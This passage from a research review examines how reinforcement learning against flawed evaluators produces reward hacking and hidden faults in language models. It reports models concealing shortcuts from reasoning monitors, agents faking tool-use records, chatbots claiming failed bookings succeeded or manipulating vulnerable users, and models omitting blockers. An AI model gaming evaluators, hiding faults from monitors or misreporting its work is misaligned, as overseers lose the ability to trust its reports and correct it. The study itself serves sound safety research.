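Some sellers also stay silent when proof is costly. If proof costs 10 points, a seller with a product worth less than 20 stays silent. A seller with a product worth exactly 20 would have 10 points left after paying for proof, which is also the average value of all the products below 20.

The assumption that sellers can't lie is the hardest to meet with AI agents. An agent that writes its own test results can claim that every test passed, and an evaluator that treats missing results as a bad sign then rewards the false claim. Unravelling requires evidence that the agent can't forge, such as a log that another program keeps.

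With evidence of that kind, suspicion can get around the drawback of leniency. Suppose an agent that fixes a fault can prove it at no cost. The evaluator's suspicion then no longer applies, and fixing earns 1 − k. The condition for ranking fixing first and hiding last becomes

$$k < a < s + h$$

The desired order is now possible even if hiding a fault takes less effort than fixing it. If s is 0.3 and the effort of fixing and hiding still subtracts 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, a deduction of 0.35 for admitted faults leaves 0.7 for a proven fix, 0.65 for reporting the fault and 0.6 for hiding it. Without the proof, fixing would earn only 0.4.

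### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally tested these conditions. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In this run, Google penalised shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

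Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, even though terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, which on its own would suggest that the penalty had worked. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the evaluator could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less.

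The run appears to have met all five conditions. The evaluator overrated unmentioned shortcuts because they could escape the penalty. The model controlled what it wrote in its reasoning. Google's mistake was to penalize mentioning a shortcut more than using one without mentioning it. At the start, 11.2% of shortcuts already went unmentioned, so training could reinforce that behavior. Google's figures don't measure how hard it was to hide shortcuts or to avoid them, but the rise in signs of shortcuts suggests that hiding them was easier.

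Filtering alone can't easily explain the result. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Filtering would have increased honest solutions by the same factor as unmentioned shortcuts, but honest solutions can't have quadrupled while shortcuts were becoming more common.

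The figures don't distinguish concealment, where the model stops mentioning shortcuts it used to discuss, from displacement, where it switches to shortcuts it had never discussed. A model can also take a familiar shortcut without reasoning about it at all.

Baum and colleagues cite a similar result from Baker and others (2025). When researchers added a monitor of the agent's written reasoning to the reward, the agent behaved better under light training pressure. Under heavy pressure, it kept exploiting flaws in the task but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

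### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Filtering is a particular concern when people rely on a trained system's work to decide what is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making more capable AI systems safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to secretly pursue its own goals. The researchers argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

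Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If developers train agents on human feedback for these tasks, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of. Mistakes that people notice lose reward and become rarer, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people miss. The human reviewers who then check the finished research tend to miss the same mistakes. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises an agent's work for it more strongly.

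Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers miss because people rarely make them. For example, an agent might test whether a model schemes against its developers and name the test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name.

In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not happen in safety research, because developers could deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

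The argument is convincing about the share of mistakes that reviewers miss, which rises whenever training filters out the visible ones, but less convincing about their number. In the database example, filtering alone cut faulty scripts from 40% to 15%, though almost all the remaining faults were invisible. For invisible mistakes to displace sound research, reviewers would also have to approve work containing them more often than sound work. That is plausible if a confident but flawed argument is easier to write than a sound one, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure it.

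The cited error rates don't settle the matter either. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are serious faults, but the developers could detect them. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to train agents on human approval and then check the agents' work against answers the reviewers didn't have.

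### Selection, habits and goals

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives reasons for caution about arguments of this kind. Turner objects to the idea that a trained agent must want reward and will look for any way to get it. The training algorithm uses reward to change the network, strengthening whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin, which strengthens the AI's thoughts about putting trash away. If the AI never presses the button itself during training, the reward never strengthens thoughts of pressing it.

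The first implication is that training doesn't directly reinforce behaviour that the policy never tries. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make this precise with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let T be the share of outputs with some trait, such as clearing the log. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability, and let ω̄ be its average over the outputs with the trait. The change in the trait's frequency is then

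$$\Delta T = T\,(\bar\omega - 1)$$

In the first round of the database example, ω̄ is 1.29 for scripts that lose records and clear the log, so their share grows from 0.30% to 0.39%. If T is zero, the change is zero, however much reward the trait would have brought. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, where a trait that no output displayed couldn't spread, even if it was associated with reward.

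The equation contains only frequencies and the factors by which training changes them, so it also shows why concealment, like deceptive inflation, doesn't require intent or any model of the evaluator.

A reward can make a trait more common without targeting it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. In the test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, and hardly any if they had been right 25% of the time or less. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

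Selection can favour hidden faults without any learning. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping only high-scoring outputs can be enough to exploit an evaluator's weakness. Suppose someone asks the untrained database agent for eight scripts and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The chance of keeping a script that has lost records and cleared its log rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. The agent hasn't changed, so the increase can't come from learning.

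Turner's point about untried behaviour has limits in a neural network, because each update affects many outputs at once. If training reinforces clearing one log, the policy may become more likely to delete a failed test or leave a fault out of a summary, even if it has never done either. Wahi adds that language models normally give every possible sequence of words some probability, so in practice it matters whether a behaviour is common enough to turn up during training.

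Turner's essay also implies that an agent rewarded for hiding faults need not acquire the goal of deceiving anyone. The reward could strengthen a habit of clearing logs, a preference for tidy output or a plan to mislead the evaluator. All three earn the same score if the evaluator reads only the log, so no one can tell from the score which one training has produced.

A habit of clearing logs and an aim to deceive would lead to different behaviour if the evaluator started to check the database as well. An agent with the habit would go on clearing logs, even though this no longer helped, and would leave the missing records where the evaluator could see them. An agent that aimed to deceive might add fake records. It might also leave harmless warnings in the log, which an agent with the habit would remove. Further training could still make the habit more flexible if flexible hiding earned more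 reward.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen more readily. They argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and open to manipulation, and they list concealed errors among the typical results. This claim about what training produces in capable models goes well beyond the selection effect. Baum and colleagues make the weaker claim that training favours agents that comply only when someone would notice a violation. They don't assume that these agents have developed goals of their own, or that every training run produces such an agent.

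Some current agents think about their evaluators. Baum and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit as intended, and agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these targets. Many believed the automatic scorer would check their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some faked records of their tool use.

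Apparently nobody had built the check that the agents were worried about, so hiding from it couldn't have earned them anything on this test. They were therefore acting on a false belief about the evaluator. Earlier training may have rewarded similar behaviour, but we can't tell from the incident whether the belief came from that training or from the agents' general knowledge of how people run tests.

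## Experiments with human raters and model judges

When researchers plant an error in an arithmetic checker, they know where it is and can compute the right answers themselves. Human raters and model judges make errors that nobody has fully listed, so researchers need a more accurate measure of quality than the evaluator's verdicts to find out whether training raises apparent quality faster than true quality. They usually get one by giving the evaluator too little time to check properly, withholding information or using a weak model, and then comparing the evaluator's verdicts with an answer key or a stronger judge.

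### Confident text and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured raters' mistakes without training a model. They asked online workers to look for ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such ratings would therefore be penalized little for factual errors.

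In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The workers overlooked many factual errors, which take more effort to check than a confident tone takes to notice, and they overlooked more in assertive texts. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the workers thought they contained more.

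Assertive texts also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. If assertiveness itself raises the rating, training on ratings should make models more assertive whether or not they become more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating, but the two models differ in many other ways.

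### Time-limited raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

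The standard for correctness was stricter. For the passages, it came from several people who had answered the questions without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, about 34 per problem.

Training on the raters' verdicts would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

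| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder or easier questions can't explain the rise.

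With the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and the raters' overall error rate rose by 7.4 points. Combined with the rise in approval, these figures imply that wrong answers the raters approved grew by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, while right answers they approved grew by only 0.1. Nearly all of the apparent improvement was therefore mistaken approval, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

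The new mistakes were largely in places that raters didn't have time to check. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find because the program was tidier. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on their tests. In its answers about the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

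The raters were trying to judge correctly, since they earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

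### The dispute over the set-up

Other researchers who hoped to build on the study later went through its published code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward models received no passage during training, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. When the critics repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

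These restrictions change what the passage experiment tests, because they leave the model almost no way to earn more reward except by arguing more persuasively. A model that can't find the right answer can't learn to give it more often, and a reward model without the passage can't check whether an answer is right.

The critics first used the Chatbot Arena reward model to reproduce the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Their prompts marked which quotations appeared in the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

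A further run used the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy was much lower than with the full passages, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text accounts for much of the lost accuracy. The original decline must also have depended on something else, perhaps the older model or the order in which it answered and reasoned.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The critics pointed out that the paper mentions neither restriction and presents its training as standard practice. They also argued that judges in the earlier studies cited to defend the paper had other ways to check an argument.

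The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Nobody has tested whether the model from the corrected set-up would mislead people. The critics also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were too long for the model's input limit, so the model may have lacked information it needed. They didn't rerun that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of its result.

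The measurements of the raters remain valid whatever bugs the training code had. People with little time approved many more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the passage experiment shows what happens when a reward function can't check an answer against its source, and it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

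### Simulated users and failed bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this second kind of feedback, though with language models simulating the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these simulated users. After each round, the chatbot learned from the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

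In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The researchers know that the booking failed, so they can check the chatbot's claims. The original chatbot almost always behaved properly. Within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong, or to question whether the user should travel at all.

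The task closely resembles Lang and colleagues' software installation example. The experiment also showed that a chatbot discovered the dishonest options through ordinary sampling alone, even after its developer had trained it to be safe.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example with a discouraging remark about the weather in New York. The filtering model could recognise a false claim more easily than a remark like this, so the chatbot shifted to behaviour that the filter was more likely to miss.

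In another task, users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again. Some users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage only them. It could do this because it had information about each user's background, which helped predict who would reward encouragement. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training.

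A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can't target individual raters in this way. The researchers also chose situations where they expected problems, and they consider the feedback realistic only for certain minorities of users. The same behaviour appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that training can produce such strategies when the feedback rewards them, but its users were simulated, so it doesn't measure how often real people would give such feedback.

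### Biases planted in a model judge

When researchers replace the rater with a language model, they can repeat the evaluation thousands of times and add errors of their own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started with a judge that scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second model detected a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer itself:

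$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

Both models were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The researchers planted four biases in each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They considered exploitation to have begun once the biased score clearly exceeded the judge's own score and the feature the bias rewarded had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

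| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
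| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | | Never | |
| Health | A fixed format | | Never | |

For comparison, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4 on the health benchmark and 33.3 on the instruction benchmark. The untrained model scored 42.8 and 31.7.

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, calculated over the first 60 steps. Features with ratios near or above 1 spread early, because training reinforced them along with the good answers that contained them. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with their trigger phrases in arithmetic. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which tended to accompany poor answers, but self-praise then did the most damage, leaving the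 policy well below its starting level on health questions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were too rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have changed this. How hard a feature is to produce also matters. When asked directly, the policy met the format requirement only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. After it discovered the format bonus, it adopted the format slowly, and the size of the bonus barely affected the pace.

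*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) works towards predicting exploitation before training starts. It combines how often a policy produces a kind of cheating answer with how often the judge accepts it. For two kinds of cheating answer, one judge would have rewarded fewer than 0.17 responses per training step, so the researchers saw no point in training against that judge.

These planted biases added a bonus that outweighed part of the judge's own score, but that score was still available, so the biases are not blind spots. The experiment shows how a policy finds an exploitable error, but not whether a judge's natural errors occur in what it can't check.

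### A judge's own errors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did not alter the judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in half of the runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in the other half. They treated the judgments of three of the most capable models then available, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as correct.

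Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and calculated how much of this new credit was wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts gave credit that most of the reference models would have withheld, so the initial 39% is not the share of its verdicts that were wrong.

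The weak judge's scores kept rising steeply after the reference models' scores had levelled off, so the amount of undeserved credit was growing as well as its share. The share may also have risen partly because genuine improvements became scarcer late in training. HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same problem. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

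The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Both judges had all the information, so most of these errors come from careless reading rather than a blind spot.

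The rubrics had a more serious gap. After the medical run with the strong judge, the reference models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

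About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer needs is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or bloated. Training raised the share of content criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The judges could recognise many of the faults when asked for an overall opinion, but those faults hardly affected the rubric-based reward. The reward can therefore have a blind spot even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

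*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same outcome using physician-written criteria not used in training. The trained policy covered more of the rubric but scored below the untrained model on how appropriate its answers were. One answer about an emergency didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it.

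When a model serves as the measure of truth, it can share the training judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. When judges that reason before giving a verdict provided the reward, the trained policy's answers also earned undeserved high scores from the stronger judge that served as the reference. The policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. If the researchers had relied on that reference, they would have mistaken the exploitation for excellent writing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their reference models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but the reference models could still share errors.

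A judge's errors can also make a policy too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when several judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse to answer as a rule, although the judges' doubt was a matter of degree. Combining the judges into a jury did not remove the doubt. Errors tied to the form of an answer carried over to new questions, but errors tied to one particular answer did not.

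### Better models and less visible mistakes

A judge may miss more errors as the models it judges improve, even when no model is trained against it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The researchers used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's mistakes weren't confined to the hardest problems.

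Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Stronger models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judge has to work through the problem itself to catch such a mistake.

If the judge accepted 95% of right answers from both models, its Youden's J would fall from 0.63 on the weaker model to 0.12 on the stronger one, leaving much less of the signal for training a strong model. More mistakes would not necessarily get through, because stronger models make fewer of them. Suppose the weaker model is right half the time and the stronger one 85% of the time. Accepted mistakes would then make up 16% of all the weaker model's answers and about 12% of the stronger model's.

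Zhou and colleagues compared different models without training any, so the fall from 68% to 17% doesn't measure the effect of training. A model that learned only from a perfect answer key could also make subtler mistakes as it improved. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, false positives rose while accuracy did not change. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much audits on fixed outputs understate a judge's exploitable errors.

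### Obstacles left unmentioned by GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a change that resembles the failed bookings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's announcement, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, but that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

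OpenAI doesn't identify the cause. An evaluator that never looked for the missing file might have given higher scores to reports that didn't mention it, but a general preference for shorter reports could have had the same effect. The success of the extra instructions shows only that the models can mention an obstacle when told to. Google could trace the effect of its accidental penalty on Gemini's reasoning by comparing similar training runs. Comparing two finished models can't isolate a cause this way, because many things changed between them.

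### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for model judges. Policies have exploited both biases that researchers planted and errors that the judges already had, in mathematics, medicine, science and instruction following. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs against one judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. In another study they cite, training against judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training against judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

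This evidence comes from a narrow range of models, almost all from the Qwen family and rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues each use a single run per setting or a single pairing of policy and judge, so their percentages and step counts may not carry over. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it recurs with different judges and tasks.

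The claim that the gap lies specifically in what the evaluator can't check has weaker support. The failed bookings and the programs that passed a rater's few tests fit it well. But many of the exploited errors in model judges came from misreading text that the judge had in full.

There is little evidence about human raters. Hosking and colleagues measured people's mistakes but did not train a model. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot using simulated people. Only Wen and colleagues had people judge the same model before and after training, and their set-up is disputed. None of these three studies trained a language model directly on the verdicts of the people whose mistakes it measured.

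All these experiments also need someone who knows the truth, so they can't measure a blind spot that the researchers share with their raters. The dispute over the passages would be easier to settle, because time-limited raters could judge the model from the corrected set-up. This would show whether their false positives still rise when the model can find the right answer and the reward can detect it.

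## Which remedies work on which kind of error

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. If the errors are random, a designer who knows these rates can use arithmetic to undo their average effect, but this doesn't help against a phrase that fools the checker every time. Other remedies are similarly specialised, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that researchers have tested almost all of them against only one kind of error. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

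### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with a corrected reward, using the false-positive rate f and the false-negative rate n:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - n} = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

With the 20% error rates, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. The checker accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

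Subtracting the group's average removes f, so the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. This makes the updates larger without changing their direction, which matters most when a KL penalty competes with the reward. In the simplified case where a checker with J = 0.6 left the policy at 73% accuracy, the correction would raise accuracy to 93%, the same as with a faultless checker.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. In one comparison, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 76.47% to 79.12%. Correcting only the rewards lowered accuracy to 72.82%, although that change should make no difference according to the paper's algebra. Results may therefore vary by several points between runs, which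 is more than the full correction gained.

The gains are clearer in the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last two rows of the table use harder problems than the others.

| Model | False positives, false negatives | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.69% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.69% | 34.98% | 38.53% |
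| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.33% | 48.38% | 56.34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 52.24% | 24.87% | 31.58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30%, 40% | 52.76% | 52.56% | 53.02% |

Under heavy noise, the correction recovers only part of the loss. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1, so an accepted answer gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4. These rewards are right on average, but each one is far from the true value. The first row is harder to explain, since corrected updates should match clean ones, not outperform them. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but variation between runs could have contributed.

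The designer also has to know the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on a fifth of the training problems, about 1,494, for which they had the right answers. By their formula, a sample of this size estimates J only to within about 18% to 24% for the two reward models they used for mathematics. For programming, they used a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs. The correction raised one policy's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

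Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They also derive one that needs only the false-negative rate, because it only has to get the average direction of the update right. A small language model estimates that rate during training by rechecking answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 10% of the rejections go to this model. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' work as effectively a change in the learning rate.

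The format errors were systematic, but they were false negatives, which a policy can't exploit. No correction that uses only the verdict can fix exploitable false positives, because an accepted wrong answer gets the same corrected reward as an accepted right one. Once every answer contains "python" and the checker accepts them all, every advantage is zero and stays zero when divided by J.

The corrections also fail on wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers. They tested the second correction by Cai and colleagues, using the true error rates, and four other modified algorithms. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels.

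This is probably because error rates differ between questions. If the key to a question is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to it, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive on average. A correction based on the average strengthens the push towards right answers where J is positive, but also the push towards wrong answers where J is negative. Using separate error rates for each question would solve this, but anyone who could estimate them could probably correct the key instead.

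Zhu and Kang found the same failure with mistakes people had made. They found and repaired errors in 372 of 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the repaired examples than on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the repaired examples, and one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

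### Learning from only some of the verdicts

If some verdicts are more reliable than others, training can use only the more reliable ones. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) compares noise correction with a selective method that makes only updates that meet a preset risk limit. The selective method was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate under five kinds of verifier noise, but its coverage was 37% to 42%, compared with 80% to 87% for noise correction. Its lead was smallest when two verifiers made correlated errors, as one would expect if agreement between them makes wrong verdicts look reliable.

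*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* deals with verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not, such as a short set of tests for a program, so training relies on the rejections. How much a policy can learn this way depends on what share of wrong answers the verifier catches. Public tests for programs caught 82% to 91%, a checker for logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%.

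This approach avoids giving wrong answers credit for passing, but it doesn't remove their advantage. When training makes rejected answers less likely, the remaining answers become more likely, including wrong ones that the verifier can't detect. Training therefore still favors wrong answers that pass the tests over wrong answers that fail them.

### Occasional access to the truth

A designer may have a trustworthy checker that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough by alternating their flawed arithmetic checkers with a faultless one. When the flawed checker accepted near misses or any answer containing "Certainly", using the faultless checker for one step in ten mostly made learning slower instead of letting it plateau. When the flawed checker accepted any answer containing "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse,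 and preventing it required the faultless checker at every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, using the faultless checker every second step requires 64,000 of its verdicts, compared with 12,800 for every tenth step.

Even when accuracy recovered, the policies usually kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so only the faultless checker still affected training. If the faultless checker were removed, nothing in the reward would keep the reasoning correct.

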